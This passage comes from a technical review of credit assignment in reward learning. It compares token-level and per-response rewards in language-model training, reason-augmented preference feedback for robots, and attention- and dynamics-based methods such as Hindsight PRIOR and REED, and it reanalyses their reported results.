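Because of the same restriction, redistribution can show which tokens affected the reward model's score, but not why the person preferred a response. If the model has learned to favour long answers, Shapley values will give credit to padding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method also passes on any mistake in the original score.

One can also train the reward model on smaller units from the start. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns scores for sentences from comparisons of whole responses. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) does this for short stretches of text, and finds that the resulting policy is worse when an ordinary reward model, trained on whole responses, scores the stretches instead. This resembles the mismatch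 that Taranovic and colleagues found in robot tasks, and it is a reason to doubt any rule that uses such a reward model to score incomplete text. In the same experiments, some finer units did no better than one score per response.

### The case for one score per response

*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the whole response can be treated as a single action, without a token-by-token view, because adding a token has no random consequences and the reward arrives only at the end. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most training of this kind still assigns rewards to whole responses. Zheng and colleagues go further than GRPO and also measure, for the response as a whole, how much the policy has changed since generating it. Their algorithm therefore keeps or discards entire responses when it limits an update.

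Tokens that share a score can still receive different credit. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) found that GRPO raises and lowers the probabilities of tokens in similar proportions in good and bad responses, although the two get advantages of opposite sign. It proposes that this happens because updates from different responses interact. Suppose the model also writes "Slow start. Weak ending.", which gets a lower score. The updates to "slow" and "start" cancel because both reviews begin with these words, while "great" becomes more likely and "weak" less likely. Comparisons of similar robot segments isolate a single step in the same way. They also share the same limit, since the harm done by "slow" can't be detected until the model samples a review without it.

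Theoretical results on learning from totals also offer some support. Jia and colleagues conclude from their results that any advantage of step-by-step feedback probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms, not from a lack of information in the totals.

The best recent evidence for the single score comes from a paper that set out to improve on it. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, compared several rules on Qwen3-14B with the same starting point and training settings. *RED* (2024) gives each token the change in the reward model's score as the text grows, much as RUDDER does, and had reported gains over single-score training. P2T, from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate how the score would change if a neutral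 filler replaced the token. Hu and colleagues' own method, DATC, sets each token's advantage to

$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T \cdot \text{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\,d}{\tau}\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens and d_t is the predicted change in the score if the policy makes token t more likely. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. In a good response, tokens with a high d_t get more reinforcement, and in a bad one, tokens with a low d_t get more suppression. The table gives win rates in per cent against reference answers on two public tests.

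| Rule | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One shared advantage (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 32.6 | 27.0 |

The shared advantage did far better than RED and about as well as P2T, so a plausible way of dividing the score can be worse than not dividing it. DATC did much better than the shared advantage, and its lead disappeared when the same weights were put on the wrong tokens. One score per response is therefore a strong baseline, but dividing the score among the right tokens can improve on it. DATC added 6–9% to the computing time. When training began from a model that already followed instructions well, DATC's lead on AlpacaEval shrank to 73.7 against 72.8, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

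P2T did much better on mathematics, where Wu and colleagues used a reward model trained to score each step of a solution. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven tests was 48.0% with a reward for the final answer alone, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% when P2T also divided each step's score among its tokens. With P2T, a smaller model matched the best accuracy of answer-only training in a quarter to a third of the training steps. The quality of the reward model mattered about as much as the method, since accuracy fell from 53.8% to as low as 50.0% with weaker reward models. Preference training usually lacks a reward model that scores single steps, which may be why P2T gained nothing in that setting.

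Token-level credit also helps more when a response has several separate rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) assigned each reward to the tokens it concerns. This improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in writing database queries, where each response had three rewards, and by 2.4 to 3.2 points in following instructions with five to thirteen requirements.

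## Asking people which part decided their choice

Attention weights and Shapley values estimate what made one behaviour better than another without consulting the person who compared them. Several research groups think that person should assign the credit instead. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every pair of clips, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward network can fit all the labels using colour alone, and more pairs like these won't correct this. The person could correct it with one sentence, such as "because it picks up the large box".

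When people explain their choice, they usually name a property of the behaviour, such as size or speed, and seldom a moment. Anyone using these reasons for credit assignment still has to work out which steps of the segment account for that property.

### From a sentence to a stretch of the clip

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people type why they chose a clip. GPT-4 receives the comment and the researchers' list of features (distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed). For each feature in the comment, it reports whether the person liked what the robot did and whether the value was high or low. A program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest. An extra term in the loss raises the rewards of stretches the person liked and lowers those of stretches they disliked. This term can lower the reward for a mistake in the preferred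 clip, even though the comparison alone pushes all of that clip's rewards up.

However, the person doesn't choose the stretch. For the comment "Did not hit a human", GPT-4 reported a high distance to people as good. The program would then credit the moment when the robot was farthest from everyone, possibly in an empty part of the room, rather than the moment when it steered around someone.

Holk and colleagues recruited 43 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. The remaining 40 each compared 20 pairs of clips of a simulated robot moving among three people. Half were invited to give reasons and did so for 61% of the pairs in which they had a preference. With 400 comparisons per group, the trained robot's reward settled just above 0.8 with reasons and around 0.6 without. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader about which feature a reason mentioned 86% of the time and about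 whether the person liked it 77% of the time. In 12% of cases it named a feature that the person had not mentioned.

### Separating a cause from what accompanies it

Hwang and colleagues do without a list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a segment σ as a list of numbers e(σ), which a trainable network computes by combining the representations of the steps. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The segment's reward is e(σ) · θ, and the method splits it into a part along the reason and a remainder:

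$$r_\parallel(\sigma) = \frac{(e(\sigma)\cdot\psi)\,(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}, \qquad r_\perp(\sigma) = e(\sigma)\cdot\theta - r_\parallel(\sigma)$$

The stricter of two versions of the loss is

$$L = L_{CE}(r_\parallel) + \lambda_{eq}\big(r_\perp(\sigma^1) - r_\perp(\sigma^0)\big)^2 + \lambda_{ratio}\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel| + |r_\perp|} - \alpha\Big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, but it explains the choice using only the part along the reason. The second penalises any difference between the two remainders. The third keeps the reason from accounting for the whole reward, since a segment may have other merits that the person did not mention. The looser version requires only that the difference along the reason be larger than the difference in the remainders.

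Suppose ψ is (1, 0), standing for size, and θ is (1, 1). If the network represents the preferred clip as (1, 1) and the rejected one as (0, 0), the reward difference is 2, and half of it comes from the second number, which might be colour. The ordinary loss is 0.127, the same as if the preferred clip were (2, 0). ReCouPLe's first two terms distinguish these cases. With (1, 1), the reason accounts for a reward difference of only 1, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.313, and the remainders add a penalty of λ_eq. With (2, 0), the cross-entropy loss is 0.127 and the penalty is zero.

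In the first experiments, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward ranked a pair correctly. Other tests used a new Meta-World task and a pushing task in which the background colour had matched the labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

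| Test | No reasons | Reasons as a separate prediction | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the cube, trained on two tasks | 60 | 62 | 82 | 63 |
| Same, trained on four tasks | 71 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Same, four tasks, from camera images | 53 | 81 | 96 | 96 |
| New Meta-World task | 55 | 55 | 66 | 63 |
| Pushing, background colours swapped | 37 | – | 71 | 79 |

The penalty on the remainders accounts for most of the gain. Removing it lowered average accuracy after the colour swap from 87% to 73% in the two-task setting, close to the result without reasons. The network therefore needs both the reason and a loss that stops other features from explaining the choice.

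None of these reasons came from people. For the cubes, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In Meta-World, a program compared the two segments on each component of the known reward, such as grasping or lifting. It then picked a component at random, favouring those where the preferred segment had the largest lead, and supplied a matching sentence. These reasons always matched what the simulated teacher valued, whereas people can be mistaken about what they value.

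ReCouPLe also does not identify which steps to credit. Its loss depends on each segment only through the segment's combined representation, so a reason such as "keeps a firm grasp" specifies which property to credit but not which steps had it. The network has to learn that from other segments, as in ordinary preference learning, though fewer irrelevant features interfere.

### Reason tags from human annotators

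Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did collect reasons from people. Annotators compared 350 pairs of paths that a simulated off-road robot took around obstacles. For each choice they ticked one or more tags, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The network predicts a reward for each step and, from the average of its internal features over the preferred clip, the probability ĉ_k that the person ticked tag k. With c_k equal to 1 for a ticked tag and 0 otherwise, the loss is

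$$L = L_{CE} - 0.2\sum_k \big[c_k\log\hat c_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-\hat c_k)\big] + 0.001\,L_{reg}$$

L_reg penalises large rewards and abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. The tags influence the rewards only indirectly, through the internal features that both predictions share.

The robot then trained on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators also compared the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows each method's success rate and the percentage of comparisons in which the annotators chose its path.

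| Added to the comparison loss | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 33 | 65 | 23 |
| Reason tags | 73 | 65 | 68 | 67 |
| Regularisation | 75 | 68 | 82 | 82 |
| Both | 78 | 67 | 73 | 80 |

The tags clearly helped compared with the plain loss. But regularisation, which doesn't require people to give reasons, helped at least as much on both measures at either weight. Adding the tags to regularisation raised success at the lower weight and reduced it at the higher one. Nayak and colleagues accept that regularisation is a strong alternative. Much of the tags' benefit may therefore have come from a general stabilising effect on the network. With 30 attempts per method, differences of a few points are also weak evidence.

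### Several judgments of the same pair

A person can also express reasons by comparing the same two attempts on several axes. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask which attempt was better in speed, which in carefulness, and so on. The reward model takes the axis's name as an input, and each answer adds a Bradley–Terry loss for that axis. They then train the policy by imitation, with the attempt's score on every axis as an extra input. At test time, the user requests high scores.

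On four tasks with a real robot arm, this policy succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 33% for a policy trained the same way on overall preferences for the same pairs. Collecting more pairs for the second policy, so that both had about the same number of labels, raised its success rate only to 34%. The difference was large when the arm had to move toast to a plate with a spatula (70% against 10%). In that task, one attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might deliver the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. It is hard for people to say which of these attempts is better overall, and even harder to train a policy on their answers.

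People named their own axes only in the toast task, where they used 41 different labels for 295 pairs. In the other three tasks, the researchers set the axes in advance. The gains there were also substantial, so judging each axis separately seems to matter more than being free to name the axes. In a simulated task of moving two objects, separate judgments reached 84%, against 79% for an equal number of overall labels, a difference within the error.

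Torne and colleagues also report better credit assignment across the steps of an attempt. In one attempt at setting a table, the rewards for the plates, the cup and the cutlery each rose when the arm placed that item, while the overall reward jumped near the end, when nothing important happened. This is a single example, and this effect cannot explain the success rates because the policy receives only each attempt's total score per axis, not the scores of single steps.

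### Taking over from the robot

When an operator takes control of a robot, the correction refers to a specific moment and shows that the robot's intended action was worse than the operator's in that state. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses these corrections in a method called PACT. PACT does not learn a reward function, because the robot receives an ordinary reward for success. The credit problem arises when the operator rescues an attempt after the robot makes a mistake, because the success then raises the Q-values of the mistake too.

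PACT lowers the values that the Q-network learns for the steps leading up to the takeover. If a is the state's action from the policy, a′ the operator's action and s the state at the takeover, the training target for step t falls by

$$\exp\!\Big(-3\,\frac{t_{end}-t}{t_{end}-t_{start}}\Big)\cdot\max\big(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big)$$

Suppose the gripper slips off the door handle and the operator takes over. If the network assigns a value of 0.7 to the policy's next action and 0.5 to the operator's, the target falls by 0.2 for the last faulty step and by 0.01 for the first. If the operator's action already has the higher value, the targets stay the same. A second term trains the policy to imitate the operator's action and avoid its own.

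Liu and colleagues let the operator decide when to intervene, but use a network to find where the fault began. They train the network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, then mark the stretch before the takeover where this estimate drops. They acknowledge that the estimate can be wrong when movements are repetitive or when a task's progress naturally reverses.

Adding PACT to the training pipeline raised average success across five tasks on a real robot arm from 58.0% to 82.5%. It also cut the share of steps under the operator's control from 47% to 32% and training time from 81 minutes to 63. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the imitation term and 60% without the corrected targets, so the credit correction mattered more than the imitation term.

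Correcting the values did not bring them closer to the returns of the attempts. In four of the five tasks, the uncorrected values were above the returns, and the corrected values were below them by a larger margin. But the returns include the operator's rescue, so a value below them may better reflect what the robot would have achieved alone.

### What the extra answers cost

In simulations by Holk and colleagues, where a program supplied both labels and reasons, 200 comparisons with reasons led to faster learning than 400 without. As a rough guide, then, a reason is worth collecting if it takes no longer than another comparison. Typing a sentence usually takes longer than the few seconds needed to compare two short clips. Holk and colleagues gave both human groups the same number of comparisons, not the same amount of time, so their study doesn't show whether typed reasons are worth the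 extra time. Tags are quicker, but the tags in the off-road study added little beyond regularisation.

Torne and colleagues found that each label took about 1.85 times as long to collect when people answered one overall question per pair as when they judged the pair on several axes, because people watch the clips only once to answer all the questions about a pair. Judging a pair on five axes therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall judgment. For folding shorts, they spent more annotation time on overall preferences than on the axes, but the overall preferences still led to a lower success rate (30% against 55%).

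Not every pair needs a reason. When Hwang and colleagues kept reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the swapped cubes was 78%, against 82% with all reasons and 60% with none. Doubling the number of pairs to 2,000 per task raised accuracy with reasons to 91% but hardly helped the methods without ReCouPLe's loss. So reasons are most useful where the recordings never separate two features. A few pairs with the colours reversed would also separate them, if someone knew in advance that colour was the problem.

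### Whether people attend to what a world model attends to

Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR avoids this burden by using a world model's attention in place of people's. They say the method's main limitation is its assumption that the two agree, and they planned to compare the states the model marks as important with those people focus on while giving preferences. No later study appears to have made that comparison.

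Their own evidence is a set of attention maps. Besides the jump in Montezuma's Revenge, they inspected clips of a robot arm opening a window and a door, and report a large overlap between the states that mattered for prediction and those that mattered for the task. In each case they judged the overlap themselves, without asking viewers to mark the decisive moments. The maps show that a large weight can fall on a moment a viewer would probably pick. Measuring how often that happens would require many clips and a count of the unimportant moments that also get large weights.

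Eye-tracking provides a more independent test, but so far it has been used to study a related question. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with expert players in six Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. They blurred small parts of the screen to see which ones affected the agent's decisions, then compared these with a prediction of where an expert would look. The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards, and agents became more similar to people as their scores improved. But the agents often neglected what an expert would look at, such as an approaching enemy, just before losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge.

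The match also depended on the agent's discount factor and was closest at 0.9. At 0.9999, an agent playing Breakout concentrated on the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at. Guo and colleagues caution that gaze misses part of human attention, because players remember objects without looking at them again.

Newer studies of models that interpret images and text support the same conclusion. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gemma's task was to search an image, its attention weights correlated at 0.63 with the fixations of people who were also searching, and at 0.07 with those of people who were looking around freely. This is a problem for Hindsight PRIOR, whose weights are the same whatever the teacher is judging.

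The choice of network also matters. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Molmo matched human fixations much better than Qwen3.5. Some of the agreement in such comparisons comes from general habits, such as looking at the centre of an image. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), an image network spread its attention more widely than people did, even after training on human fixations. If world models also spread their attention too widely across time, Hindsight PRIOR divides credit too evenly.

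All of these studies compare places within an image, while credit assignment concerns moments within a segment. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) has a design closer to what is needed, since it records how long people look at each word of a language model's response and correlates this with a model's attention to the same words. A version for robots could have people mark the decisive moments in the clips they compare, then correlate the marks with the world model's weights. It would have to control for any tendency to favour the end of a clip, which people and networks might share.

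### Whether attention explains a model's own output

Hindsight PRIOR also assumes that attention weights show which steps the world model's prediction depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this assumption for networks that process text. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each input. They also found that very different sets of weights could produce equivalent predictions.

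An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of values. If the grasp and the pull in a door-opening clip have the same values, swapping their attention weights leaves the output unchanged but swaps the two steps' reward targets in Hindsight PRIOR.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered each attention weight freely, detached from the network that computes it, and that a trained network might never produce the resulting combinations. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the requirement that an explanation be the only possible one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) sums up their position as "an explanation, not the explanation", and reports later arguments that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

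That defence is weaker for credit assignment than for interpreting a network. Someone who wants to understand a prediction can accept one of several plausible explanations, but Hindsight PRIOR turns a single set of weights into numerical reward targets. If equally accurate world models produced different weights, the same labels would lead to different learned rewards. Training several world models from different random starting points and comparing their weights on the same clips would show how large this problem is, and would require no human labels.

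## What explains the gains in sample efficiency and reward recovery

If a world model's attention assigns credit to roughly the right steps, an agent should need fewer comparisons and perform more like an agent trained on the target reward. Verma and Metcalf tested this in 2024 on six Meta-World tasks and three from the DeepMind Control Suite. On average, Hindsight PRIOR outperformed every method they compared it with. But its auxiliary loss also evens out the rewards, shrinks them and adds information about how the environment works. Any of these effects could help an agent learn, even if the attention weights were largest on the wrong steps.

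### Hindsight PRIOR against four baselines

The baselines were PEBBLE and three extensions of it. SURF adds pairs that the reward network labels itself, RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the learned reward is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward network according to how well the agent's Q-function fits the comparisons. For each task, every method received the same number of labels from a perfect simulated teacher, either 100 or 1,000 on the Control Suite and between 400 and 10,000 on Meta-World. Verma and Metcalf ran each method five times from different random starting points.

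The scores in the table compare each agent with one trained directly on the target reward, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well over the course of training. The scores use success rates on Meta-World and returns on the Control Suite.

| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Open a door | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
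| Open a drawer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Press a button | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Unlock a door | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **Meta-World average** | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Walker, walking | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
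| Quadruped, walking | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| **Control Suite average** | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score in all six Meta-World tasks, although its lead on the button-pressing task was only 0.02. The Control Suite results were more mixed, with SURF doing better on the walker and PEBBLE 0.01 ahead on the quadruped.

Verma and Metcalf summarise these results as 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on the Control Suite. These are relative gains over the mean of the four baselines, with 0.66 against 0.55 on Meta-World and 0.59 against 0.51 on the Control Suite. The gains over the best baseline are 18% and 7%. The Meta-World figure refers to success rates, so "more reward" is a loose description of it.

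Verma and Metcalf report that all these gains are statistically significant in paired t-tests, but they do not explain what a pair was. Their t-values and p-values are consistent only if the tests used 8 pairs for Meta-World, which had six tasks, and 9 for the Control Suite, which had three. The definition matters because several measurements from one task provide little evidence about how the method would do on another. If each task counts as one pair, the scores in the table give p-values below 0.02 against every baseline on Meta-World, and from 0.06 to 0.64 on the Control Suite. Three tasks are too few for such a test to detect much, so the evidence for a general advantage comes almost entirely from Meta-World's robot-arm tasks.

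### Speed, wrong labels and longer segments

Hindsight PRIOR's clearest gains were in speed. In the door-opening task, it reached full success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the baselines. In the window-opening task, it ended at 100% success, compared with 80%. Verma and Metcalf also report that it reached 80% success on Meta-World with as little as half the feedback.

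That last figure mixes sample efficiency in environment steps with sample efficiency in labels. The teacher labelled new pairs every 5,000 steps on Meta-World, so an agent that learns in fewer steps has usually seen fewer labels too, but how many fewer depends on the schedule. A budget of 4,000 labels in batches of 20 lasts for a million steps, while one of 400 labels in batches of 10 runs out after 200,000. An agent that succeeds at step 350,000 instead of 550,000 therefore uses fewer labels under the first schedule but the same number under the second. Measuring how many labels a method needs would require training it several times with different budgets, and Verma and Metcalf used a single budget per task.

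Another experiment compared Hindsight PRIOR and PEBBLE using a teacher that gave wrong answers for 10%, 20% or 40% of the pairs. Hindsight PRIOR did better at every error rate, and with 20% wrong labels it still beat PEBBLE with no wrong labels. One would expect this from a loss that draws on information besides the labels. However, the experiment covered only the window-opening task, where Hindsight PRIOR already had one of its largest leads over PEBBLE.

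Another test used segments of 200 steps instead of 50. If Hindsight PRIOR helps mainly by dividing credit within a segment, its advantage should grow with segment length, because there are more steps to divide the credit among. Hindsight PRIOR scaled well to the longer segments, but PEBBLE followed a similar trend, so the test gives no evidence that the advantage grows.

Combining Hindsight PRIOR with SURF improved on SURF alone but gave no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone. The extra labels and the importance weights may provide much of the same information, or the agent may already have been near its best possible performance on that task.

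### Smoothing, dynamics or importance

Verma and Metcalf ran ablations to find out where the gain came from. They reported the results as learning curves, mostly without numbers.

One possible explanation is smoothing. Any redistribution loss discourages extreme rewards for single steps, which could steady the training of the policy. The Hindsight PRIOR paper tested this by giving every step the same weight. This variant performed about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better in some cases, but Hindsight PRIOR learned faster than both. Smoothing alone therefore explains little of the gain.

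This test does not isolate the effect of where the credit goes. The full method's uneven weights also pull the general level of the rewards towards zero, which uniform weights do not, and that level can affect how a policy trains. A better control would shuffle the attention weights among the steps of each segment. The shuffled weights would be just as uneven and would affect the level in much the same way, but they would credit the wrong steps. When Hu and colleagues ran this control for language models, their method's lead disappeared. Verma and Metcalf did not run it, so their results cannot show directly that the weights were largest on the right steps.

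A second explanation is knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The world model learns what follows from each action, and some of this information reaches the reward network through the targets. Verma and Metcalf therefore replaced their loss with one based on bisimulation, the idea that two situations are alike if they have similar rewards and lead to similar situations. For two steps i and j, the loss was

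$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |\hat r_i - \hat r_j| - \gamma\,\lVert z'_i - z'_j\rVert\Big)^2$$

Here z is the reward network's internal representation of a step and z′ is its prediction of the next one. The loss is zero when the distance between two representations equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the two predictions. This version did somewhat better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. Verma and Metcalf conclude that dynamics explain part of the gain and credit assignment explains the rest. Their conclusion assumes that this loss is a good way to teach a reward network about dynamics.

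They also tried to make the attention weights more uneven, to see whether stronger contrasts between steps would help. The new weights were

$$\hat\alpha_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{\alpha - \alpha_{min}}{\alpha_{max} - \alpha_{min}}\right)$$

Performance was about the same. Verma and Metcalf take this to mean that the original weights needed no sharpening, but the formula does not always sharpen them. It first rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1, so after the softmax the largest weight is always e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. If the approach, the grasp, the pull and the idle step start with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, they end with 0.17, 0.21, 0.46 and 0.17, a more even division than before. In a segment of 50 steps, no step can receive more than 5.3% of the credit.

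So the formula sharpened the weights only where the original ones were close to even, and flattened them elsewhere. In both cases the method worked about as well with the new weights as with the original ones. Both versions rank the steps in the same order of importance, so perhaps the method needs only a rough ranking, and the exact weights matter little.

In the last ablation, λ was so large that the auxiliary loss outweighed the loss from the comparisons, and the agent learned nothing. A reward of zero everywhere minimises the auxiliary loss, so this result is little evidence of how good the attention weights are.

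### Gains from prediction without redistribution

A method called REED, which Metcalf developed with other colleagues before Hindsight PRIOR, is a stronger test of the dynamics explanation because it uses no importance weights or redistribution. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also trained the reward network to predict the next state. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, extended the experiments to camera images and more baselines.

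The network encodes the state and the action separately, then combines the codes into one representation. One simple layer uses this representation to predict the code of the next state, and another uses it to predict the reward. Before each round of questions, the program trains the representation on every step in the replay buffer, including the many that no teacher has labelled. Actions with similar consequences then get similar representations, so they tend to get similar rewards. If the arm can pull the handle in two slightly different ways that both open the door, a label for one pull also helps the network predict the reward for the other.

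Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the prediction. In the contrastive version, the network has to recognise the true next state among several candidates. In the other version, called distillation, it only has to make its prediction ŷ point in the same direction as the true code y:

$$L = -\cos(\hat y, y)$$

A network can minimise the second loss by giving every state the same code, which makes its predictions accurate but useless. This happened regularly on Meta-World, where successive states look very similar, so the robot arm results come from the contrastive version.

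With a perfect simulated teacher and ten runs per method, the gains in locomotion were large. With 50 labels, contrastive REED scored 0.62 on the walker and 0.70 on the cheetah, compared with 0.21 and 0.35 for PEBBLE. On the quadruped, PEBBLE scored 0.38. The main table of the 2024 paper lists 0.31 for REED and 0.83 for MRN on this task, but the paper's appendix and the 2022 version both give REED 0.83, so the main table probably swaps the two entries.

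Metcalf and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in labels, with 50 labels giving the performance that existing methods reach with 500. The claim holds for the quadruped, where PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500 labels. It is somewhat generous for the walker and the cheetah, where PEBBLE scored 0.74 and 0.86 with 500 labels, and neither version of REED reached those scores with 50.

REED also changes the structure of the reward network, which could itself explain a gain. The table separates the effects of the two changes, again for a perfect teacher.

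| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New network only | New network with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweep into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Sweep into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

For the walker and the quadruped, the new network did not help without the prediction task. For the robot arm, the new network accounts for most or all of the improvement, and with 2,500 labels it scored higher without the prediction task than with it. The runs varied so much that the last two columns don't differ reliably on Meta-World. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that changing the network makes no meaningful difference, which fits the locomotion results but not the Meta-World ones.

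In another control, Metcalf and colleagues tested whether any extra task would produce similar gains. Using camera images as input, they trained the network to recognise altered versions of the same image, a task that involves no dynamics. With 1,000 labels, this raised the walker's score from 0.11 to 0.46, so training on unlabelled experience helps even without learning dynamics. REED reached 0.61 with the contrastive loss and 0.68 with distillation. With only 50 labels, the image task made no difference, while REED raised the score from 0.06 to 0.28 with the contrastive loss and 0.18 with distillation, so predicting consequences is especially useful when labels are scarce.

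This makes the bisimulation test in the Hindsight PRIOR experiments less convincing. The dynamics-aware loss in that test brought only marginal gains over PEBBLE, but REED shows that a different one can bring large gains. With 100 labels on the walker, Hindsight PRIOR raised PEBBLE's score from 0.46 to 0.60, and contrastive REED raised it from 0.34 to 0.78. Neither paper compares the two methods directly. On the present evidence, better knowledge of dynamics could explain locomotion gains at least as large as those of Hindsight PRIOR, without any credit assignment within segments. Importance weights remain a more plausible explanation on Meta-World, where REED's prediction task helped little.

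Metcalf and colleagues say REED's benefits are especially pronounced when some labels are wrong, though this varied by task. With 500 labels, making 10% of them wrong increased contrastive REED's lead over PEBBLE from 0.16 to 0.20 on the walker task but reduced it from 0.54 to 0.16 on the quadruped task. On a button-pressing task with 10,000 labels, the two methods were almost level when every label was correct, but REED led by 0.14 when 10% were wrong.

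More recent work also supports training on prediction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, trained an encoder on unlabelled recordings to predict how the state changes, then froze it. Small networks on top of the encoder learned rewards for groups of simulated users, who rated single segments as good or bad. The table shows users' average satisfaction with the resulting policies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

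| Robot | Ordinary encoder | Encoder trained on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Ant | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hopper | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The gains are smaller than REED's, but they appear in a different setting, with recorded data, conflicting users and no comparisons between pairs.

### What "reward recovery" measures

Verma and Metcalf, like Metcalf and colleagues, use "recovering" reward for a comparison between policies. Let r be the target reward, let π̂ be the policy that trains on the learned reward, and let π be a policy that trains on the target reward. The score is

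$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{performance of } \hat\pi \text{ under } r \text{ at training step } t}{\text{performance of } \pi \text{ under } r \text{ at training step } t}$$

where T is the number of training steps. The formula never looks at the learned reward function itself.

The score is an average over training, so it reflects both how quickly an agent learns and how well it performs at the end. Suppose two agents train for a million steps and are compared with a reference agent that succeeds from the start. If one jumps from no success to full success after 350,000 steps and the other after 550,000, they score 0.65 and 0.45, even though their final policies are equally good. Hindsight PRIOR's score of 0.66 therefore does not mean that its agents ended at 66% of the reference agent's success rate.

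A score can also exceed 1. On the quadruped, REED scored 1.10 with 500 labels, so its agents did better over the course of training than agents trained on the target reward. This is possible because a learned reward can give more helpful guidance from step to step than the target does, so a score above 1 doesn't mean that the learned reward matches the target more closely.

Policy performance also depends on factors other than the reward, such as how the agent explores and which pairs the program selects. An agent can even perform well when its reward contains no information about the task. Yang and colleagues trained an offline agent on a reward of zero, and it still performed well.

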